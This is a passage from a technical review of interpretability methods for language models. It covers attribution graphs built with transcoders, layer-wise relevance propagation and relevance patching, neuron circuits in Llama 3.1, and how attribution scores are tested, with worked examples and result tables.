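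Simply replacing the MLPs changes the model too much. The modified research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. (The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or found easy.) For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore make two further changes:

- They add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
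- They freeze the attention patterns and the denominators in the normalisation layers at their values on that prompt. Some rules of layer-wise relevance propagation hold the same quantities constant.

The result, called the local replacement model, has the same activations and logits as the original model on that prompt. The only remaining nonlinearity is the JumpReLU inside each feature, which outputs zero when the pre-activation is below the feature's threshold and otherwise outputs the pre-activation unchanged.

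The graph's nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}\;\sum_{p}\; e_t\cdot\big(\pi_p\,d_s^{\,\ell}\big)$$

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s^ℓ is its decoder vector for layer ℓ, and e_t is the encoder vector of t. The inner sum runs over every linear path p from that layer to t. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix. The matrix π_p combines these steps. Paths through other features do not count, because they have edges of their own.

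A single backward pass finds all the edges into t without listing the paths. It starts from t's encoder vector, with the gradient blocked at the MLP outputs, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. Each edge weight is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector with the gradient at that point, multiplied by the feature's activation. Each target node needs its own backward pass, so the computation grows with the number of active features. Attribution patching needs only one backward pass in total because it scores effects on a single metric.

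### One edge, worked through

Suppose that the source feature is active on an earlier token with an activation of 3. One attention head carries information from that token to the target's token with an attention weight of 0.25. The head's matrix transforms the source's decoder vector, and the dot product of the result with the target's encoder vector is 2. Ignoring normalisation, the edge is

$$3 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 1.5$$

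The source feature therefore adds 1.5 to the target's pre-activation. If a second head links the same two features with an attention weight of 0.1 and a dot product of −4, it contributes −1.2. The edge then shrinks to 0.3, which shows that an edge can be weak because two strong paths nearly cancel.

With only the first head, a small increase in the source's activation raises the target's pre-activation by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 times as much. Multiplying this gradient of 0.5 by the activation of 3 gives 1.5 again. An edge's weight is therefore the gradient times the activation, computed in the modified model instead of the original.

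Integrated gradients would average the gradient as the source's activation rises from 0 to 3. The attention weight and the dot product stay constant, so the gradient is 0.5 throughout and the score is still 1.5. Occlusion also gives 1.5, because a linear model has no saturation or joint effects that would make the scores differ.

This holds for the target's pre-activation but not for its activation. Suppose the target's other inputs add up to 1 and its threshold is 2. With the source active, the pre-activation and activation are both 2.5. Without the source, the pre-activation is 1, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls by 2.5 to 0, not by 1.5. Integrated gradients would not give 2.5 either. The activation's gradient is 0 until the source reaches 2 and 0.5 from there to 3, so the average gradient is 1/6 and the score is 0.5. The missing 2 is the jump at the threshold, where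 there is no gradient to average.

The graphs by Dunefsky and colleagues, Ge and colleagues, and Ameisen and colleagues do not use integrated gradients. Hanna and colleagues use them to find EAP-IG circuits, and both Marks and colleagues and Hanna and Mueller use them to score nodes in sparse feature circuits. These last three groups kept the model's own MLPs and attention, so the gradients could change along the integration path. Syed and colleagues' original edge attribution patching also leaves the model unmodified, but it uses a single gradient.

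### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which to keep, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for its target. Inputs of 1.5, −1.2 and 0.3, for example, become shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

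If a node supplies half the input of a feature, and that feature supplies half the input of the output token, the node gets an influence of 0.25 from that path. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98 per cent of what remains. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The algorithm ignores signs, so a feature that works against the output counts as much as one that supports it.

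The threshold is arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and it matters for what a reader sees. On one prompt, keeping 95 per cent of the influence left 236 nodes, the default left 55, and 70 per cent left 27. The share of the important nodes' input that the remaining graph accounted for fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. (The paper calls this share completeness too, but it is neither the completeness axiom nor circuit completeness.)

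People then group similar features by hand. In one example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed into features that promote that word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". "National" has little influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend.

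Like any attribution method with a baseline of zero, the graph needs no corrupted prompt, but it includes features that would cancel out in a comparison of two prompts, such as one that detects a maths problem. The researchers often leave such features out of their simplified diagrams, and they did not measure how much of the behaviour those diagrams explain.

### Interventions on the original model

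An attribution graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it on that model. They change a feature's activation, compute how this alters the MLP outputs over a chosen range of layers, hold those outputs at their new values, and run the remaining layers. Then they check whether later features and the model's output change as the graph predicts.

For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path that finds the last digit of the sum and others that estimate its size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 suppressed the last-digit path and left the estimate mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Doing the same to the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. The paper warns against reading too much into the exact numbers.

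These tests are less demanding than they look. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers that had the largest effect, and often had to push activations well below zero to change the output. Under these conditions the intervention is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because the edge is a fixed linear effect in both models. According to the paper, the informative result is whether the later effects follow. If feature A excites B and B excites C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but it may not lower C.

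In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence scores was 0.72. The scores also predicted a feature's effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

### Where the match is exact

The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only on the prompt researchers built it for and only before they change anything. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms make up any difference by definition. Even an untrained transcoder would match, with the error nodes supplying whatever part of the MLP outputs it failed to reproduce.

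Real transcoders fall between these extremes. The largest ones left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent in the research model and 21.7 per cent in Haiku. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

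The two models can diverge after an intervention because the original recomputes its MLPs, attention patterns and normalisation, while the local replacement model keeps the old error terms and the frozen values. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew over later layers, with the effects diverging more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect the missing normalisation is the cause. They froze the original's attention for this comparison, so the gap could be larger in a real intervention, where attention can change.

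The cross-layer design can also hide steps in the model's computation. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy, graphs built with one transcoder per layer show features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merges these steps, which makes the graph shorter and easier to read but omits the reinforcement. If the original model does work this way, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

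Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when it matters that they are off. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the declining features are off, so the graph omits them by default. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This required a pair of prompts, which the method otherwise avoids.

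### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Freezing attention avoids the saturated softmax that caused false negatives in attribution patching, but it also leaves out how the model computes its attention patterns. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows strong edges from the first "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues say they found many prompts for which this omission makes their graphs "essentially useless".

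Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual vectors, x_q at the position that is attending and x_k at the position it may attend to, with a fixed matrix W between them. Writing each vector as a sum of SAE features splits the score into one term per pair:

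$$x_q^{\top} W x_k = \sum_i\sum_j f_i\,g_j\,\big(d_i^{\top} W d_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the coefficients of the features at the two positions. With coefficients of 2 and 3 and a fixed term of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. Removing either feature removes the whole contribution, so any division of credit between them would be arbitrary. Crediting the pair avoids having to divide it, but the number of terms grows with the square of the number of active features.

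Ge and colleagues had used the same decomposition in 2024. In GPT-2 small, they found a head that helps repeat "WebM" by matching a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature for "the previous token was Web" at an earlier one. Kamath and colleagues connected such pairs to the edges of an attribution graph by measuring how much each head contributes to each edge.

That is difficult with transcoders, because the heads can combine across layers. With 12 heads per layer and the option of skipping them, there are 13 routes through one layer and 2,197 through three, even without counting the tokens on the way. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that each path goes through at most one head. However, these edges pass through the model's real MLPs, so they are no longer linear. Averaging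 gradients along a path could therefore change their scores, but the paper uses plain gradients.

In the "Sally" example, the heads responded to matches from a general search for names and from a more specific search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the team suppressed the aunt-and-uncle features in the attention scores of 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. When the team also froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

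Kamath and colleagues also found an unexpected mechanism with this method. When Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others do so if they don't. The model does not seem to retrieve the banana's colour first and then compare. When the team suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the input to these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

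The decomposition explains attention scores, not the attention pattern, which depends on how the scores at different positions compare. If a pair adds 3 to the score of every position, the softmax gives the same weights as before, even if the pair is at the top of the list. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to find the pairs that keep a head from attending elsewhere.

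### Features that switch on or off

The jump at a feature's threshold may be a common problem for predictions from such graphs. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how often it occurs in TopK SAEs. These SAEs score every feature, keep the k highest positive scores as coefficients, and set the rest to zero. The public TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of their 32,768 features at each token.

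Li took pairs of SAEs from neighbouring layers, set one active feature in the earlier layer to zero, and measured the effect on the later layer. Across five public pairs, this changed which features were active in the later layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the coefficients.

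An ordinary attribution graph misses these changes because it updates only the features that were already active. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. An intervention lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1. The graph predicts that the second coefficient will fall to 2.9 and the third will stay at 0. In fact, the third feature replaces the second, so the second coefficient falls to 0 and the third rises to 3.

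Li proposes the margin graph, which adds the predicted change to every feature's score and then selects the top k again. The table gives the median error relative to the true change in the coefficients, so predicting no change would give an error of 1.

| SAE pair and intervention | Ordinary graph | Margin graph |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, feature set to zero | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| The same pair, feature halved | 0.702 | 0.042 |
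| The same pair, feature reduced by a tenth | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, feature set to zero | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M with ReLU SAEs, feature set to zero | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The ordinary graph does well when the intervention is small, because few features switch on or off. It also does well with ReLU SAEs, whose coefficients fall gradually to zero instead of jumping. Anthropic's transcoders are in between, because they don't fix the number of active features, but each feature still jumps at its own threshold. Li did not test transcoder graphs, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

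The experiments keep the model's real attention and MLP between the two SAEs, so path averaging can improve the predicted scores. On SAEs that Li trained, integrated gradients followed by a new selection almost eliminated the error. But the averaging takes several gradient evaluations per intervention, and rerunning the layer is exact. On a data-centre GPU, rerunning it for 48 interventions took 2.93 milliseconds, while even the margin graph, which needs no averaging, took 10.3 milliseconds.

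The margin graph predicted the features better than the ordinary graph did, but it predicted the model's output worse. Li put each graph's predicted coefficients back into Pythia-70M at layer 4 and compared the resulting change in the model's preference for the correct verb form with the change the intervention caused. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, compared with 0.237 for predicting no change. The test covered only one task and one pair of SAEs.

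The cause is the SAE's error term. In the example with three features, if the two features that swap places have perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap moves the reconstruction by 3√2, or about 4.2, although the scores moved by only 0.1. The model's real activation may hardly have moved, and if so, the SAE's error must change by almost the same amount in the opposite direction. Li's test held the error at its old value, so nothing cancelled the jump. The ordinary graph leaves out both the jump and the change in the error, and these omissions largely offset each other.

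## Layer-wise relevance propagation in circuit discovery

Attribution graphs freeze the attention weights and the normalisation denominators so that one feature's effect on another is linear. Attribution researchers had frozen the same quantities in transformers three years earlier, but they did it so that the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) would sum to the model's output.

LRP passes the output score backwards through the network as "relevance". In a linear layer, each neuron j divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value:

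$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 6, and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1 to its value of 3. The inputs receive 4/3 × 6 = 8 and −1/3 × 6 = −2, which add up to 6. This is LRP's conservation rule: the relevances in every layer have the same total, which is the output score. The rule is stricter than the completeness axiom, which constrains only the scores of the inputs. (In practice, bias terms absorb some relevance, and most implementations add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

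The relevance can be written as R_i = x_i ρ_i, where ρ_i takes the place of the gradient in gradient times input. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) calls ρ_i the propagation coefficient. Substituting this expression into the formula above cancels the neuron's value and leaves ρ_i = Σ_j w_ij ρ_j, which is how backpropagation passes a gradient through a linear layer. With this basic rule, LRP differs from gradient times input only where the network is nonlinear.

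### Rules for transformers

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that gradient times input breaks conservation in two parts of a transformer. One is layer normalisation. Doubling every number in the residual stream hardly changes the normalised result, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero. The relevance that reaches the layer's inputs is

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

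where y is the layer's output and ε is a small constant in the denominator. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance is left.

Conservation also breaks in attention heads. A head's output depends on its input through both the vectors it mixes and the attention weights it gives them. If the two vary together, the relevance scores no longer add up to the right total.

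Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisation denominators as constants. This makes attention and normalisation linear, so LRP's ordinary rule conserves relevance. In code, this takes a few stop-gradient calls on those quantities, followed by gradient times input. The queries and keys get no relevance, because they affect a head's output only through its attention weights.

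*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) keeps the constant denominators but lets relevance flow through the attention weights to the queries and keys. It uses the gradient of the softmax, which does not conserve relevance. The softmax gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when every attention score is zero, and *AttnLRP* treats this as a bias that absorbs part of the relevance.

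AttnLRP passes all the relevance at an MLP's activation function to the function's single input. For an activation function g with input z, this multiplies the propagation coefficient by g(z)/z, whereas backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the derivative g′(z).

Achtibat and colleagues tested the scores by replacing tokens from most to least important, then in reverse, and measuring the area between the two curves. For Llama 2 7B predicting text from Wikipedia, the area was 10.9 for AttnLRP, 7.9 for the 2022 rules, 4.1 for integrated gradients and 0.2 for gradient times input.

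Sending relevance through the attention weights does not always help. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested how highly each method ranks the subject of a sentence when the model chooses a singular or plural verb. A score of 1 means the subject always comes first. On Llama 3.2 1B, AttnLRP, which does this, scored 0.81, and LRP with constant attention weights scored 0.53. On GPT-2 small, AttnLRP scored 0.63 and the constant-weight version scored higher, at 0.71. Gradient times input did no better than random scores on GPT-2 small. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the model families differ.

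*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also supports treating attention weights as constant. LRP with constant attention weights matched the measured effect of removing one part of the input at a time more closely than AttnLRP did, and the paper identifies the softmax rule as one source of AttnLRP's errors.

### The half rule

Products need a separate rule because gradient times input gives the two factors scores that add up to twice the output. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 and outputs 6, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so that factor's score is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the second factor is 2, so its score is also 3 × 2 = 6, and the total is 12. The half rule, which GIM also uses, divides each gradient by two, so each factor gets 3 and the total is 6.

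A programmer can apply the rule without changing the network's output by replacing the product ab with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab + \big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,ab\big]_{\text{const}}$$

where the software treats the bracketed term as a constant. The sum is still ab, but only the first half has a gradient. Arras and colleagues used this construction to prove that AttnLRP, like the 2022 rules, is gradient times input on a modified network.

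The rule matters most in the gated MLPs of newer language models. For each neuron, these MLPs compute two numbers from the same residual stream, pass one through an activation function, and multiply the result by the other. Arora and colleagues prove that when the activation function's ratio g(z)/z is held constant, gradient times input doubles the attribution of every path through such an MLP. With that ratio fixed, doubling the MLP's input quadruples its output, and gradient times input equals twice the output for any function that scales this way.

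The half rule conserves relevance by splitting it equally between two multiplied factors, but it does not always estimate the effect of a patch well. In the product 2 × 3, setting the 2 to zero while the 3 stays fixed lowers the result by 6, whereas the half rule predicts a fall of only 3. The two factors' scores do sum to the effect of removing both together, as happens when an intervention removes a source they both depend on. As with GIM, this holds only for a baseline of zero.

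The result can also depend on how a programmer writes the computation. AttnLRP's general rule divides relevance equally among the N factors of a product. For 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, each factor gets 10 if the computation is a single product, but multiplying 2 by 3 first and then the result by 5 gives the factors 7.5, 7.5 and 15. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* points out that the rule therefore violates implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same scores.

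### The same operations in attribution graphs

The table compares the rules of Ali and colleagues, AttnLRP, the RelP experiments, the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues. "Gradient" means the method uses the operation's own gradient.

| Operation | LRP (2022) | AttnLRP | RelP | Neuron circuits | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
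| Normalisation denominator | constant | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Attention weights | constant | gradient, with products halved | gradient | constant | constant |
| Activation function in the MLP | gradient | ratio g(z)/z constant | ratio constant | ratio constant | transcoder replaces the MLP |
| Product in a gated MLP | gradient | halved | halved | halved | transcoder replaces the MLP |

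Outside the MLPs, attribution graphs treat every operation as the 2022 rules do. The two methods also give the same result inside an active transcoder feature. Above its threshold, the feature outputs its pre-activation unchanged, so the ratio g(z)/z and the derivative are both 1.

LRP and attribution graphs differ mainly in how they treat the model's MLPs. LRP keeps the model's own neurons and linearises each at its current value, whereas an attribution graph replaces the neurons with learned features and puts whatever those features miss into error nodes. LRP needs no extra training and has no reconstruction error, but researchers have to interpret neurons rather than learned features.

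Attribution-graph pruning and LRP also divide credit differently. Pruning ignores the signs of the inputs, so inputs of 1.5, −1.2 and 0.3 get shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. LRP divides each input by the signed sum, 0.6, which gives shares of 2.5, −2 and 0.5. The LRP shares add up to 1, as conservation requires, but they grow very large when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel.

RelP takes its rules from LRP papers and cites a source for each one. Arora and colleagues say in a footnote that they developed the same method concurrently. They also cite LRP for the half rule, so they separately reached only the idea of using LRP's rules to find circuits.

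The only evidence that attribution graphs drew on LRP is that the operations match and LRP had them first. Making a transformer linear on one prompt requires handling the attention weights and the normalization denominators, and the simplest way is to hold them constant, so two groups could easily have arrived at this separately. Arora and colleagues cite the 2022 LRP paper and the attribution graphs of Ge and colleagues and of Ameisen and colleagues as examples of replacement models, but this groups them in hindsight and does not show that one group learned from another.

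### Relevance patching

Researchers had used LRP to score internal components before RelP. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) stopped the backward pass at the attention heads to score heads rather than words. Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to find which neurons mattered when Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed a sentence about where ice bears live with "Arctic". When they switched off a neuron associated with cold and strongly activated one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Arras and colleagues suggested in February 2025 that LRP might be better than gradients at locating the components behind a behaviour.

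RelP, short for relevance patching, puts the propagation coefficient into the formula for attribution patching:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{orig}})\cdot\rho(a_{\text{orig}})$$

RelP takes the coefficients ρ from the original run and the replacement activations from the patch run. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching. The scores need not add up to the change in the metric, because LRP conserves the sum of a·ρ, while RelP multiplies ρ by the difference between two activations.

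Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patches on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. They scored the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models. The table gives each method's correlation with the exact effects, with attribution patching first.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
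| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

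RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its largest gains were on the residual stream and the MLP outputs, including the first MLP of GPT-2 small, where Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable. In most models it hardly changed the results for attention outputs, and in GPT-2 small it made them slightly worse. Its correlations were lowest in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the results don't show that RelP stays accurate at the scale where exact patching takes the most compute. Correlation also doesn't measure whether RelP's estimates are the right size.

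The paper lists a rule that holds attention weights constant, but according to its appendix, the experiments did not use it. The rule for gated MLPs does not apply to GPT-2 and Pythia, which have none. The improvement in those models therefore comes from only two changes to the backward pass, one in normalisation and one in the activation function.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated the subject–verb agreement experiment of Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, with the same SAEs. Feature circuits from RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP's neuron circuits were more faithful, as were its feature circuits without the attention and MLP error nodes. RelP also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture, and the count of passes doesn't include that work.

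### Why an altered gradient can predict better

The true gradient is the best linear predictor for very small changes, but a patch is often a large change. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute RelP's advantage to noisy gradients in deep networks. Two small calculations suggest a more specific reason.

SiLU, an activation function common in gated MLPs, multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. At z = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28, and its derivative is zero. Setting the input to zero raises the output by 0.28, but the true gradient gives an estimate of zero change. LRP instead uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.22 here, and 0.22 × 1.28 gives the correct 0.28.

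The ratio of output to input works because it is the slope of the straight line from zero to the current point, which equals the average gradient between them. LRP therefore gives the same score as integrated gradients for this one function when the baseline is zero, without needing intermediate points. The score is only an approximation for other baselines. For example, changing z from −1.28 to 1 raises the output by 1.01. The ratio at −1.28 gives an estimate of 0.50, which is closer than the estimate of zero from the true gradient.

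Normalisation causes a similar problem. Suppose the residual stream has two numbers, the model divides both by the vector's length, and the metric is the first number of the result. A patch that changes the stream from (1, 0) to (0, 1) lowers the metric from 1 to 0. At (1, 0), however, the change in length cancels any small change to the first number, and a small change to the second has no first-order effect. Both gradients are therefore zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. If the length is held at 1, the gradient is (1, 0), and its dot product with the change (−1, 1) gives the correct effect of −1.

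Treating the denominator as constant is exact here because the patch rotates the vector without changing its length. Replacing the whole residual stream with its value from a similar prompt may have nearly the same effect, which would explain RelP's gains there. A large MLP output can also rotate the stream substantially, whereas one attention layer usually changes it less.

For other patches, the true gradient is more accurate. If the patch changes the stream from (1, 0) to (2, 0), the metric does not change, as the true gradient correctly predicts. Holding the length constant instead gives a predicted rise of 1. This may partly explain why Zhang and Wang found GIM, which also holds the normalisation scale constant, less accurate than attribution patching for individual heads. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out any effect that a component has by changing where later heads attend,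 as happens in attribution graphs.

### Circuits of neurons in Llama 3.1

Arora and colleagues (January 2026; ICML 2026) used RelP to revisit the comparison between neurons and learned features. Marks and colleagues had found that circuits of neurons needed far more nodes than circuits of features. Arora and colleagues argue that the choice of neurons and the attribution method both put neurons at a disadvantage in such comparisons.

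Earlier comparisons had used the numbers in an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the MLP's hidden activations, before the final matrix mixes them into the residual stream. Unlike the numbers in the output vector, each hidden activation comes from its own nonlinear function, which encourages it to take on a separate role during training.

They tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the four subject–verb agreement tasks from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They selected nodes on 300 pairs of sentences per task, tested the circuits on 40 other pairs, and replaced everything outside a circuit with its average value. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection. The SAEs' error terms could also enter a circuit if they scored highly enough, which again helps them.

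Circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP outputs. When found with integrated gradients, they still needed somewhat more nodes than circuits of SAE features. When found with RelP, they needed about as many nodes as circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

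This version of RelP follows the rules in the table and also freezes the attention weights. It found better circuits than integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. RelP slightly improved circuits of MLP SAE features but not those of residual stream SAE features. The method only selects the neurons, and Arora and colleagues test every circuit on the original model, so the altered gradients can't make a bad circuit score well.

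The results were similar without corrupted prompts, using zero as the baseline. The paper's proof of the completeness axiom also applies in this setting. The main experiment instead multiplies the coefficients by the difference between two prompts, so the half rule no longer guarantees the right total. In further tests on Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, hidden neurons also gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and were competitive with SAE features.

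Other evidence is less favourable to replacing integrated gradients. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP scored below integrated gradients on all ten tasks for circuits of attention heads and MLPs. On four arithmetic tasks, it scored between 0.72 and 1.19, well above the 0.14 for gradient times input. AttnLRP differs from RelP, and attention heads and MLPs are much larger than neurons, so the result does not contradict Arora and colleagues. It suggests that the advantage of relevance propagation over integrated gradients depends on the propagation rules and the units analysed.

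Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and computed up to 500,000 edges between them. RelP gave the best edges when they also blocked the gradient through the MLPs in between, as attribution graphs do, so that each edge measured only a direct effect. Reaching 80 per cent faithfulness took about 100,000 edges, which is far too many for anyone to read.

### From Dallas to Austin

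Arora and colleagues then studied a more readable case, the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which Anthropic researchers had studied with cross-layer transcoders. To answer it, the model has to identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. They wrote 50 such questions about different cities and used the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B.

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5 per cent of the combined value of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 of these by hand, which left 257. An earlier project had automatically generated a short description of each neuron. Arora and colleagues then picked 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those the Anthropic researchers had found in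 a different model.

Multiplying each group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "states", mostly as the group's label would suggest. With the Texas group suppressed, for example, the model still named state capitals, but those of other states.

One neuron in layer 23 had a large effect across the whole set of questions. Its description refers to the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. In most of the examples, changing its activation could make the model name the state instead of the capital, such as "Texas" instead of "Austin".

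The interventions are good evidence that these neurons affect the answer in the expected way. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because people who already knew the earlier result chose 23 of the 257 neurons by their descriptions. The six groups do not explain what the other 234 neurons do, though those also passed the attribution threshold.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. Their code also computes gradients one after another, which uses the hardware inefficiently. However, the method does not require an SAE, so researchers can apply it to a new model, or to many stages of one model's training, without first building a dictionary for each.

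## How attribution scores are tested

GIM finds good circuits, but Zhang and Wang found that it predicts exact patches less accurately than plain attribution patching. How well an attribution method does therefore depends on the test, and the two traditions have mostly used different tests, often under the same name. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers, from both traditions, published at three machine learning conferences. The model's classifications matched the team's on 88 per cent of 25 spot checks. In 56 per cent of the papers, the researchers claimed to test whether their explanations were faithful, but only 11 per cent of papers contained a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners the team also surveyed, 44 per cent said that not knowing how to check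 an explanation's quality was a challenge.

### Axioms, deletion and random weights

A researcher can prove that a method meets axioms such as completeness and implementation invariance without running an experiment. These axioms rule out some bad methods but often leave several acceptable ones that give conflicting scores.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels or words first and measure how quickly the output changes, as Achtibat and colleagues did for AttnLRP. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly. The main weakness is that an image with many blacked-out pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange rather than because those pixels mattered.

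The same kind of test works on internal components. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang and colleagues replace the highest-ranked attention heads and MLP parts with their corrupted activations and measure how much the metric changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic check: an explanation of a trained model should change if someone destroys what the model has learned. For the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. In deep networks, they replaced trained weights with random ones, either in a single layer or in progressively more layers, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second check, they trained a model on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

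*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. For an image of the digit 0, most methods produced very similar heatmaps for the properly trained model and the one trained on random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient at each ReLU, among the methods that failed.

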